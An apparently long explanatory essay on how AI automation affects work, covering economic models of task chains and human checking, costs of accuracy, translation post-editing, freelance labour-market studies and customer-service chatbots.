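An insurer can give easy claims to AI and hard ones to staff, but each claim also involves several steps: reading the form, looking up the policy, calculating the payment and writing to the customer. If AI does all four, a person can check the result of each step or only the final letter. Checking only the letter takes less time, but a mistake at any step can make the letter wrong.

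Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a theory of automation on this trade-off. They use the term "AI chain" for consecutive steps that AI does with a single human check at the end. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would check only the draft report.

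In the model, a person asks the AI for the whole chain, checks what comes back and tries again if it is wrong. The time this takes on average is:

expected human time = time per attempt ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × ...)

The time per attempt covers instructing the AI and checking its final output. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time at each of three steps, it gets the whole chain right 73% of the time, and the person needs about 1.4 attempts on average.

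### A job with five steps

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a worker 10 minutes by hand, and each AI attempt takes 12 minutes of the worker's time however many steps it covers. Giving the AI a single step never saves time, even if it always succeeds, because 12 minutes is longer than 10. Giving it several steps in a row can save time, because one 12-minute attempt covers them all. The table shows the fastest arrangement at different success rates.

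| AI success rate per step | Steps done by AI | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 50 minutes |
| 74% | 3 | 49.6 minutes |
| 76% | 4 | 46 minutes |
| 78% | 5 | 41.6 minutes |
| 85% | 5 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 5 | 15.5 minutes |
| 99% | 5 | 12.6 minutes |

The worker does all five steps by hand when the AI's success rate on each step is below about 74%, and none of them by hand once it reaches about 77%. This change reduces human time only from 50 minutes to 44. The AI still gets all five steps right in little more than a quarter of its attempts, so the worker spends those 44 minutes instructing it and checking its work three or four times.

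Human time can't jump in this model, because it is the only thing the firm is trying to minimise. The firm switches to a new arrangement when it starts to take less human time than the old one, so at the moment of the switch both take the same amount. In the earlier example of a fixed check, human time dropped from 27 minutes to zero because the firm accepted escaped errors in exchange.

The benefit of further improvement does jump. Just before the AI takes over the fifth step, another percentage point of success saves about 1.8 minutes. Just afterwards it saves 2.8, because it now improves five steps instead of four. At a 95% success rate, it saves only 0.8. Demirer and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern, in which the returns to better AI shrink while the arrangement stays the same and, in almost all cases, jump when it changes. They compare this with steam engines, electricity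 and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

A gradual fall in human time can still be quick. If the AI's failure rate per step halves every year from the point where chains first save time, human time falls from 50 minutes to 24 after one year, 17 after two and 14 after three.

Some workers may also lose their work suddenly even if the firm's costs change smoothly. Suppose a specialist does all five steps by hand, and someone paid half as much can check the AI's final output. If the firm switches directly from the specialist to the checker, it does so when 100 minutes of the checker's time cost the same as 50 minutes of the specialist's. The firm's wage bill is the same just before and after the switch, but the specialist loses the whole job.

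Over longer periods, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. In the model, a worker who does more kinds of task needs more skills and so earns a higher wage for every minute, including those spent on simple tasks. But splitting the work between people adds the cost of handing it over. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A cleaner would do it for less, but calling one in the middle of a lecture would cost more than the professor's time. AI removes the need for many of the skills used inside a chain, which makes it cheaper to give one person a broad job. It also makes handing over work cheaper, which favours narrow jobs. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

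### Why the order of the steps matters

AI may take over a step that a person does better, just because it lies between steps that suit AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | By hand | Per AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

If the firm considered each step separately, a person would do the first two by hand and use AI for the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6 minutes. The AI usually fails at the second step, but each attempt at the chain takes only the four minutes needed for the last step, so making nearly four attempts is still faster.

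A step that AI can't do at all has the opposite effect, and the size of that effect depends on where the step falls. Suppose the AI succeeds 95% of the time at four steps of the five-step job and never at the other. If the impossible step comes last, AI can do the first four in one chain, and the job takes 25 minutes. If it comes in the middle, the chain splits into two, each with its own check, and the job takes 37 minutes.

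Both cases would get the same exposure score, because AI can do four of the five steps in each. Demirer and colleagues call the scattering of steps that AI can do "fragmentation", and give an example in which it prevents automation entirely. The firm in the example gives AI two of four steps when they come in one order, and none when the same steps come in another.

### What three tests found

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it was actually doing, and what order the steps came in. They used the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* to identify the steps AI could do, and Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with its Claude chatbot to identify the steps it was doing.

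The order of tasks was harder to find because the US Department of Labor's catalogue lists the tasks in each occupation but not their sequence. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini put them in a plausible order. As an alternative, they used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had recorded the steps in order. This catalogue had no data on AI, so the team matched each step to the most similar task in the occupational data. With this rough matching, only 4% of the steps counted as done with AI, compared with 13% of the occupational tasks.

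| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Yes, 1.45 steps on average | Yes, 1.16 steps on average |
| A step is more likely to use AI if the steps next to it do | Yes, by 4 to 6 percentage points for each neighbour | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does less where the steps it could do are scattered | No clear effect | Yes |

The runs were short, but longer than if the steps had been in random order. The estimate for neighbouring steps comes from comparing similar tasks or occupations. In these comparisons, a step two places away made no clear difference, as expected if most runs contain only one or two steps.

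The third prediction matters most for whole jobs, and the evidence for it is mixed. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where the order of the steps is known well enough. That is plausible, because relying on a language model's estimate of the order would make any real effect harder to detect. But the business processes cover a narrower range of work, and their AI labels are less reliable.

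All of these results are associations. Adjacent steps often resemble each other, and someone who has opened a chatbot to draft a letter may use it to edit the letter too. The team also counted any use of AI, whether or not a person checked the result before the next step. In the theory, the time savings come from skipping those checks, but the data show only that people use AI for neighbouring steps.

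None of the tests shows whether work reorganises suddenly as AI improves, because they don't follow the same work over time. Anthropic published the usage data in 2025, and people may now give AI longer sequences of steps.

### How much depends on the final check

The five-step calculation assumes that each step succeeds independently, and that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If the AI fails at several steps because the same case is hard, failures will be concentrated in fewer jobs, and more jobs will succeed than the calculation predicts. But the AI will probably also fail on a hard case when it tries again, as GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated errors in the test by Kelly and colleagues suggest.

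These two departures partly offset each other. Suppose the worker tries the AI once and does the whole job by hand if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 95% per step, the job takes 23 minutes on average, rather than 15.5, if failures are independent, and 14.5 minutes if they all fall in the same 5% of jobs.

The length of the check matters more. Demirer and colleagues assume that a person can check the end of a long chain as quickly as the end of a short one. They correctly argue that chains would still have an advantage if each extra step lengthened the check by less time than doing the step separately, but the advantage could be much smaller. If every extra step added five minutes to each attempt in the five-step job, chains wouldn't save time until the AI succeeded about 90% of the time at each step. At 95%, the job would take 41 minutes instead of 15.5, and even a perfect AI would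 leave 32 minutes of human work.

The check gets longer when mistakes in earlier steps don't show in the final output. A clerk can see at a glance whether a parcel has the right address, however many steps went into printing the label. But a sales report based on the wrong year's data can read just as well as a correct one, so the data scientist may have to recheck the analysis and the data.

The model also assumes that the reviewer finds every error. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one failed attempt in ten. AI takes over all five steps once its success rate reaches 78% per step, and at that rate 71% of its attempts fail. About one in five of the jobs the reviewer approves would then contain an error. Few clients would accept that, so the firm would have to wait for a better AI before using such a long chain.

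If the client tolerates errors in only 1% of jobs, and the steps done by hand contain none, the firm can adopt chains only at these success rates:

| AI success rate per step | Steps done by AI | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95.3% | 0 | 50 minutes |
| 95.3% | 2 | 43 minutes |
| 96.8% | 3 | 33 minutes |
| 97.6% | 4 | 23 minutes |
| 98.1% | 5 | 13 minutes |

Human time now falls by 37 minutes while the success rate rises by less than three percentage points. If the failure rate halved every year, this change would take about 16 months, after a long period in which better AI made no difference to the worker. A low tolerable error rate can therefore make human time drop suddenly, even though chains on their own would reduce it gradually. The firm still checks in this example, but it had to wait until the check was good enough.

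### The tasks that people keep

AI can also change the value of the work it leaves to people. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so a product with one useless part is useless even if its other four parts are perfect. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

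In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. The benefit of automating one task therefore depends on how many others the firm automates, so automating several together may make sense even when automating them one at a time does not.

Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks and spends two hours on each, reaching 80% quality. Spending three hours on a task would raise its quality only to 82%, but spending all six would raise it to 99%. A machine can do two of the tasks at 75% quality.

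| Tasks done by machine | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 51% |
| One | 0.75 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 50% |
| Two | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.99 = 56% |

In this example, automating one task makes the result slightly worse, but automating two makes it better. If the machine had improved gradually, the firm would have gone directly from automating no tasks to automating two once the machine's quality reached about 72%. With other numbers, the firm might automate the tasks one by one, so automating several tasks at once is possible in this theory but not inevitable.

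The worker's pay may then rise. If the machine's quality on its two tasks improves from 75% to 95%, overall quality rises from 56% to 89%, so a mistake by the worker spoils a more valuable product. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise as long as people still do a task that limits the whole. They argue that exposure scores, which add up the risks to separate tasks, overstate displacement in such jobs. Whether a worker benefits also depends on how many others can do the remaining task. Autor and Thompson describe inventory clerks who lost pay when software took over the skilled part of their work.

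Another reason to automate tasks together is that performing one task can make a worker better at related ones (Trammell 2026, *Workflows and Automation*). A lawyer who reads contracts closely, for example, may negotiate better. If AI could read the contracts but not negotiate, the law firm might still have the lawyer read many of them, and the AI would add little to the firm's output. Once AI could also do the rest of the related work, the firm would no longer need to keep the lawyer in practice and could use the AI fully. In Trammell's model, automating the last tasks in such a group therefore raises output by more than automating the first few.

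In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec reaches a similar conclusion about the last step. While some steps still need people, machines and people are complements, so more of one makes the other more useful. Once machines can do every step, they become substitutes for people, and adding more machines reduces the demand for workers. In the model, workers' share of output rises during partial automation and starts to fall when automation becomes complete.

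Suppose processing a loan application takes an employee an hour, including six minutes for the final decision. If AI does everything except the decision, one employee can handle ten times as many applications. The bank may want more employees if cheaper processing brings in more than ten times as many customers, and otherwise it will want fewer. Either way, those six minutes are worth more to the bank, because they are now the only employee time needed to complete a whole application. If AI later makes the decision too, they lose most of their value.

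Rising pay during partial automation is weak evidence that a job is safe, because the same theory predicts that pay will fall once AI can do the last step. But the theory doesn't show whether or when that will happen. If customers insist on talking to a person, for example, the last step may stay with people even after AI can do it.

### Why a firm may stop short of full automation

All of these arguments assume that AI quality improves on its own. Li and colleagues instead treat it as something a firm pays for, so they expect many firms to stop short of full automation.

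Their argument starts from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI improves as developers use more data, larger models and more training, with each further increase bringing a smaller improvement. Suppose each halving of the error rate costs ten times as much as the one before. If cutting errors from 10% to 5% costs $10,000, cutting them to 2.5% costs another $100,000, and to 1.25% another $1 million. Each halving also removes fewer errors than the last, so it saves less labour. This work builds on Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who showed that the returns to training computer vision systems diminish in a consistent way across many tasks, making very high accuracy very expensive.

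Rearranged, the cost equation is:

total cost = labour cost without AI × (1 − share AI could do × share of that saved) + cost of AI

Li and colleagues apply the model to computer vision, so the "share AI could do" is the part of the work that involves looking at things. Greater accuracy raises both the "share of that saved" and the cost of the AI. A firm chooses the accuracy that minimises the total cost.

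Li and colleagues estimate how much labour a given accuracy saves by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. Psychologists found in the 1950s that people take longer to choose when the answer is more uncertain. If a radiologist has to choose among 16 equally likely findings and AI narrows them to four, the uncertainty halves, from four yes-or-no questions needed to identify the finding to two. In the model, the decision time also halves.

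The table applies the equation to a hypothetical factory that spends $100,000 a year on inspection, 60% of it on looking at products. One AI system would save 80% of the looking, and a better one would save all of it. The table also shows what happens if ten identical factories share the cost of each system.

| System | Labour cost | AI cost for one factory | Total | AI cost shared by ten | Total |
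|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Saves 80% | $52,000 | $15,000 | $67,000 | $1,500 | $53,500 |
| Saves 100% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 | $44,000 |

Partial automation is cheaper for a factory that pays for its own system, because the better system would save another $12,000 in labour but cost another $25,000. Fully automating the visual checks becomes cheaper if three or more factories share the cost of the better system.

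Li and colleagues find the same pattern in data on the US economy. They identified 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts on how accurate the work has to be. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to break each task into smaller decisions, and human coders checked the results. If each firm develops its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation.

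The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm that does the same task. The Brookings paper on computer vision estimated a similar rise. Firms that adopt such a system typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

Labour can fall suddenly in this model too, at the moment a firm adopts AI. Suppose the factory can buy only the system that saves 80% of the looking. The system would save $48,000 a year in labour, so the factory would not buy it for $50,000 a year but would for $45,000. Its labour cost would then drop at once from $100,000 to $52,000. A small fall in price can therefore cause a large fall in labour, because the factory replaces wages with payments for AI. This can't happen in the chain model, where human time is the only thing counted. Across an industry, labour would fall more smoothly, because the system would be worth buying for large factories before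 small ones.

### How long partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But their equation gives the cheapest choice at today's prices, and AI prices can fall. If both systems cost the factory half as much, partial automation would cost $59,500 in total and full automation $60,000. If prices then fell even slightly further, full automation would be cheaper. Partial automation stays cheaper only while the extra cost of near-perfect accuracy is larger than the wages that accuracy saves.

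General models make that less likely. Li and colleagues estimated their costs from experiments in which they fine-tuned vision systems, or trained them further for particular tasks. A firm that uses a general model gets most of its accuracy from the developer's training instead. The developer spreads the cost of that training over all its customers, much as the ten factories share one system but on a far larger scale. A new version can make a firm's system more accurate without any investment by the firm.

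Li and colleagues allow for this in part. In their theory, a firm starts with a general model and pays only to close the gap between its accuracy and what the task requires. Partial automation should therefore last longest where developers have little reason to close the gap themselves, such as when a factory has to teach a system to recognise rare defects in a product that nobody else makes. For tasks that millions of people do in much the same way, such as reading invoices, partial automation may last only until the next model release.

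The equation also omits the costs of errors and of checking the AI's work, which are among those that matter most in deciding whether to keep a person involved. It includes wages and the cost of AI, but its labour term covers only the work that the AI leaves undone. The accuracy levels from the survey take the place of a tolerable error rate.

These omissions could change the result in either direction. If the factory had to spend more than $13,000 a year checking the partial system's work, full automation would be cheaper, provided it needed no checks. But when the ten factories share the systems, full automation is cheaper by only $9,500 a year per factory. If a person working with the partial system would catch defects costing each factory more than that a year, keeping the person would be cheaper.

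Even if general models eventually make full automation possible, the last tasks may take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improves how well machines do their existing tasks and allows them to take over new ones. Under some conditions, people keep a share of the tasks permanently. Under others, automation eventually becomes complete, but its last stages are always slow because the share of tasks done by people falls over time as a power law. For example, if that share were 20% after 10 years, it might be 10% after 20 years and 5% after 40.

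This result describes the average over a whole economy, so automation could move slowly overall even if individual occupations changed suddenly, one after another, as each reached its own threshold. Growiec's theory would then apply to each occupation separately, and a worker's prospects would depend less on the economy's average than on whether AI could do the last step of that worker's job.

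## Translation and the test of an inflection point

Machines have produced complete translations for years, yet people still check some of them before use. The Swedish news article *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month. Translating that much would take 20 million professionals, each working 20 days a month at 2,500 words a day. Most of that text would never have gone to a human translator.

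The tolerable error rate varies more in translation than in almost any other task. Someone browsing a foreign web page can put up with several mistakes in a paragraph, and a firm might accept a few in an internal memo. But one wrong word in a contract can change who owes what, and a wrong unit in hospital discharge instructions can kill a patient. Translation therefore has no single break-even error rate, even when the same software handles all of these texts. John Zimmerman, whose Open Knowledge Association translates Wikipedia articles with AI, told the BBC that machine translation alone is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. He also called leaving out the human a real temptation across the industry.

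### Why the buyer can't check

People usually buy a translation because they can't read one of the two languages. A manager who commissions a report may notice that a figure looks wrong, but a hospital administrator who orders a leaflet in Vietnamese usually can't tell whether it gives the right dose. A buyer who can read the translation but not the original can judge only whether it flows. This used to help, because awkward sentences in a machine translation were often mistranslated too, but current systems write fluently even where they are wrong.

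Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, found an AI translation that had changed the symbol for micro to milli, which makes a dose 1,000 times too large. She told the BBC that such errors have become much harder to spot because the text sounds natural. Ariella Baltié, who translates legal documents, found two serious errors near the start of one AI translation. It translated the French term for a claimant as "the requester" and changed a phrase identifying a woman as the wife of Y into a statement that she was marrying him.

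A buyer can ask a second system to translate the text back and compare the result with the original. This would probably expose the wrong unit, as would a simple program that compares numbers and units. But "requester" can be translated back into French as *demandeur*, the correct legal term, so the buyer would see nothing wrong. Someone has to read both versions to find errors like that, and the buyer has to trust that person.

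Errors also take longer to find in fluent text. In Lijo's model, this gives a reviewer reason to stop sooner, even if the remaining errors do as much harm as before.

### When correcting costs as much as translating

In post-editing, a translator checks a machine's draft against the original and corrects it. Agencies commonly pay for this by the hour, or by the word at a discount from the full translation rate.

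Suppose a translator needs two hours to translate 1,000 words and charges $100, or $50 an hour. If she corrects a machine draft instead, the agency pays half the full rate. Comparing the draft with the original takes her 40 minutes, and each correction takes another two minutes.

| Corrections per 1,000 words | Time | Translator's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | $75 |
| 10 | 60 minutes | $50 |
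| 25 | 90 minutes | $33 |
| 40 | 120 minutes | $25 |
| 60 | 160 minutes | $19 |

If a draft needs more than 40 corrections, the translator would be faster starting from scratch. Between 10 and 40, post-editing saves time and halves the client's bill, but the translator earns less per hour than before. That is displacement in the sense of lower pay, even if nobody has lost a job. Below 10, the translator earns more per hour, at least until the agency asks for a bigger discount. Even a perfect draft takes 40 minutes to check, so post-editing lets a translator handle at most three times as much text, and the translator needs that extra text to fill the same hours.

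Payment by the word also rewards translators who skim. A translator who reads only the machine's version and fixes what sounds odd can finish much faster, and a client who can't read both languages won't notice. Huang and colleagues describe this problem, in which paying workers to check helps only if the employer can observe the checking.

Zimmerman measured how much correction AI drafts needed in 119 Wikipedia articles covering ten language pairs. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article, and the translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. An editor who cared only about meaning could have left the rest alone, but would still have had to read everything to find the errors that changed it.

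He concluded that the drafts had to be reviewed before publication. His organisation's reviewed work has had problems too. According to Colliander, Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the organisation's paid translators in spring 2026 after finding invented material, including false source references, in their AI translations. Zimmerman writes that editors flagged far fewer than 1% of the articles.

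François Yvon, a research director at France's national research centre, the CNRS, expects the real breakthrough only when systems can flag uncertain translations. Translators could then read only the flagged sentences, as reviewers do with invoices. Without flags, a large part of post-editing is fixed, and the translator can't safely shorten it. Checks with a large fixed part are the most likely to end abruptly.

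### Where the law requires a translator

American health programmes that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review some machine translations. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR), a regulation under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination (Section 1557), requires this review when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge notes would meet at least one of these conditions.

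The Department of Health and Human Services justified the requirement on the grounds that error rates in the studies it reviewed were "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. But the rule sets no error rate below which a hospital may stop checking, so the requirement would remain even if AI became more accurate than qualified translators.

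McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* explains that under HHS guidance, a translator must review critical texts "as soon as practicable". That wording could allow an urgent translation to reach a patient before the translator has reviewed it.

A court ruling in October 2025 struck down other parts of the same regulation but left the translation requirement in place. A Federal Register (2026) notice lists the affected provisions, which concern gender identity, and confirms that the others remain in force. The translation requirement isn't on the list and was still in the code on 20 July 2026. HHS said in June that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination based on national origin. These protections are the legal basis for most language rights.

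Enforcement could still weaken. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability, which covers policies that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, under Title VI, an older civil-rights law. The change concerns a different set of regulations, but hospitals may feel less pressure to pay for good translation, because poor translation usually results from saving money rather than from hostility to patients.

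Other bodies recommend more checking than the rule requires. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* describes advice that every translation should have a second stage of review, for example by another translator. An industry standard offers a cheaper way to help buyers who can't judge a translation themselves. MasterWord (2025), a language company, says the standard recommends labelling each text as either a "bilingually reviewed translation" or an "unedited machine translation", so that a patient can at least learn whether anyone has checked it.

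### A model in which AI helps workers, then hurts them

Most translation has no such legal protection, so what happens to translators depends on their clients. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong propose that AI first brings freelancers more work and later takes it away.

Their model has *n* workers who offer the same service. AI can complete a share *a* of the tasks in each job, which lowers the worker's cost of doing a job from *c* to (1 − *a*) × *c*. That is the productivity effect. But as AI improves, some clients use it instead of hiring anyone, so the size of the market, S(*a*), shrinks. That is the displacement effect. The workers compete by choosing how many jobs to take, and the more jobs they all take, the lower the price. Solving the model gives:

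jobs per worker = (S(a) − (1 − a) × c) ÷ (b × (n + 1))

Here *b* is how much the price falls for each extra job. A small improvement in AI therefore helps workers if it lowers their costs by more than it shrinks the market. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, because word spreads and specialised software appears. The two effects are equal at some level of AI, which they call the inflection point. Beyond it, every further improvement reduces both workers' jobs and their profit.

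The table shows a made-up case with nine workers, where *c* is 40, *b* is 1 and the market shrinks from 100 to 60, following the formula 100 − 40*a*².

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per worker | Price per job | Earnings | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 46 | 276 | 36 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 37 | 248 | 46 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 27 | 189 | 49 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 17 | 113 | 46 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

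The inflection point is at 50%, where further improvement in AI starts to reduce the number of jobs each worker gets. If AI goes from doing 50% of the tasks to 60%, each worker loses about 0.6% of their jobs, so this is not a threshold model in which a small improvement causes a large change. Earnings fall throughout this example, even while workers are becoming better off, because competition passes the savings on to clients. A fall in the number of jobs is therefore better evidence than a fall in earnings that AI has passed the inflection point.

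The model leaves out errors and review, so any task that AI completes counts as finished without post-editing. Suppose checking a job done entirely by AI cost the worker 10, and checking part of a job cost proportionately less. AI would then save the worker at most 30 instead of 40, and the inflection point would come at 37.5%. But the difficulty of checking also makes clients slower to drop their translators, which would delay the inflection point. Which effect matters more probably depends on the text.

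Tolerable error rates could also make the market shrink much less smoothly than the model assumes. If half of all clients would accept the same error rate, they might all stop hiring translators soon after AI reached it, and the number of jobs would drop sharply, as in the argument for sudden change.

### What happened to freelancers after ChatGPT

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on a large online platform where clients hire freelancers for individual projects. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes such platforms as spot markets for short-term, usually remote work. Clients can therefore stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so the effects of AI should appear there early.

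The data run from May 2022 to October 2023, excluding the two months around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The team used freelancers in construction design as the control group because ChatGPT could do little of that work. It matched translators with control freelancers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, then compared how the two groups' work changed. It did the same for web developers. As a check, it also built the comparison group by weighting control freelancers so that their earlier record resembled that of the group under study.

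| Change relative to construction design | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, main method | −9.0% | +6.4% |
| Earnings, main method | −29.7% | +66.5% |
| Jobs, second method | −5.4% | +3.9% |
| Earnings, second method | −15.5% | +23.1% |

Both methods give effects in the same direction, but those from the second are roughly half as large or smaller. Qiao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for translation, where it could do most of each job, but not for web development, where it mostly helped with pieces of code.

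A fall of 9% in jobs and 30% in earnings doesn't show that the price of each job collapsed, because the 9% probably understates the fall in jobs. The platform's translators accepted no translation jobs in about four months out of five. The team kept these months in the data and took logarithms of the numbers of jobs. Zero has no logarithm, so the team must have added something to each number first, most likely one. In that case, the 9% applies to the number of jobs plus one. Translators averaged 0.43 jobs a month, so the fall would be 9% of 1.43, or about 0.13 jobs, which is some 30% of their work.

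The earnings figure for web developers needs similar caution, because it depends heavily on whether someone earned anything in a given month. If developers typically earn $600 in a month with work, finding work in just eight more months out of every hundred would produce the 66% increase, with no rise in pay per job.

The fall in translators' jobs began in January 2023, when they had about 7% fewer by the main method, and reached about 12% in October. Qiao and colleagues suggest that employers needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. That is plausible, since buyers can't check a translation themselves, but it would be a slower process than a sudden switch at a break-even point.

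Experienced translators, those who had done more jobs than average before ChatGPT, lost about 14% of their jobs, compared with 4% for the others. ChatGPT may have removed the advantage of experience, or experienced translators may have anticipated the decline and left. They also had more work to lose, which would make their decline look larger on this measure.

### Eleven more markets and a better model

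Under the model, if AI only improves, a market it has begun to harm cannot go back to benefiting from it. To test this, Qiao and colleagues added 11 markets, ranging from contract law to photography, and separately estimated the effects of ChatGPT's first release and GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| First release | After GPT-4 | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Further benefit | 6, including web development, project management and photography |
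| Benefit | Harm | 4, including financial planning and contract law |
| Harm | Further harm | 3: translation, business writing, language tutoring and interpretation |
| Harm | Benefit | None |

The empty last row fits the theory, but the test was easy to pass because only three markets could have moved from harm to benefit. If a coin toss had decided the direction of GPT-4's effect in each market, all three would still have stayed in harm one time in eight.

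The four markets that seem to have crossed the inflection point offer little support either. None of their declines in jobs after GPT-4 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Of all 13 markets, only writing, marketing and photography show significant effects. The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of a better model from slow adoption of the old one, since clients who took until April to trust the first ChatGPT would look as if they had reacted to GPT-4.

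The comparison with construction design may also be unreliable. Photographers gained more jobs than any other group, about 24%, although ChatGPT could not take photographs. Ten of the 13 markets gained relative to construction design. One possible reason is that demand for construction design fell for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make every other market look better and translators' losses look smaller than they were.

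### Why another study found that software demand fell

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, reached the opposite conclusion about software. They studied 1.2 million job posts on a leading freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023, using data entry, audio and video work as a comparison group for types of work that ChatGPT could do. Posts for software, app and web development fell by 21% more than the comparison group, and posts for writing fell by 30% more.

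| | Qiao and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Jobs accepted per established freelancer | Posts by clients |
| Comparison group | Construction design | Data entry, audio and video |
| Writing | −7.6% | −30% |
| Software | +6.4% (web development only) | −21% |
| Translation | −9.0% | Left out |

Posts and accepted jobs can move in opposite directions because many posts never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as 25% of posts. Suppose clients used to post 1,000 software jobs a month and fill 250. If posts fell to 790 and clients filled 266, both studies would be right. The people who stopped posting might be those with small jobs and budgets, who could now get ChatGPT to write the code.

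However, the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that the fall in posts increased competition among freelancers, which makes it less likely that the typical developer was winning more work. The comparison groups probably explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. If demand for video was growing while demand for construction design was shrinking, demand for software would look weak compared with video but strong compared with construction design. The evidence that AI hurt freelance writers is much stronger than the evidence that it helped web developers, because both studies found harm to writers despite using different methods.

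Demirci and colleagues left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. This is also a problem for the result on translators, because machine translation had been improving for years before ChatGPT. Some clients had left before the data begin, so comparing the months before and after November 2022 misses them.

### What has happened since 2023

Wider studies also found that freelance demand fell for work AI could do. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and found that demand grew after ChatGPT only in skills that AI complemented or didn't affect. According to a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), demand for work such as writing and translation fell most for short-term jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the declines for writing, translation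 and similar skills at 20% to 50%.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, gives more recent figures. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by nearly a third, from about 1.8% to 1.3%. Web development's share fell the most, by about two percentage points, and mobile development's rose the most, by 2.3 points.

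The inflection-point model could explain the fall in web development as a market that has moved from benefiting from AI to being harmed by it. But clients may have wanted apps instead of websites, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Heavy use of AI also doesn't reliably predict decline. In an earlier comparison by Chin and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, only 43 of 63 categories followed the simple pattern in which work that people often did with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and other work gained it.

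Translation was not among the 15 categories that lost the most share in the year to 2026. This is only weak evidence that demand for translators held up, because a category with 0.5% of posts could lose a sixth of its share and stay off the list. Translation may also have lost many of its easier jobs before 2025.

Freelance posts also provide little evidence about translators with permanent jobs, or about people who translate as a small part of other work. Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) links translation and image-recognition AI to fewer clerical and administrative jobs, while overall employment at the firms it studied remained stable. Some of those clerical jobs may have included foreign correspondence, but the link doesn't show that AI took over that task.

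In Sweden, 36% of translators told the trade union DIK that AI had made it harder to get assignments, and 46% said it was pushing down pay. One in three had changed career or was considering it. Almega, an employers' organisation, sees anecdotal signs that demand for translators has fallen but no firm evidence that AI is eliminating jobs more widely. The union survey relies on members' own judgment, and they may blame AI for a bad year that had other causes. Still, more of them reported pressure on pay than difficulty finding work, as we would expect if clients were switching from translation to post-editing before they stopped hiring translators.

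## Customer service, where nobody can check the answer first

A translator can correct an AI's draft before the client reads it, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a refund expects an answer within seconds. If a person had to approve every reply, the customer would wait longer and the firm would save little. Firms therefore limit what the AI may do, for example by letting it refund $50 but not $500, and have it pass some customers to a person. They also review a sample of conversations afterwards, though by then a wrong answer may already have done harm.

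Customers do much of the remaining checking. Someone who asks how to reset a router finds out within minutes whether the answer was right, but someone who asks whether their insurance covers a burst pipe may find out only when the insurer rejects the claim. Either way, the customer bears part of the harm from a wrong answer, in lost time or money.

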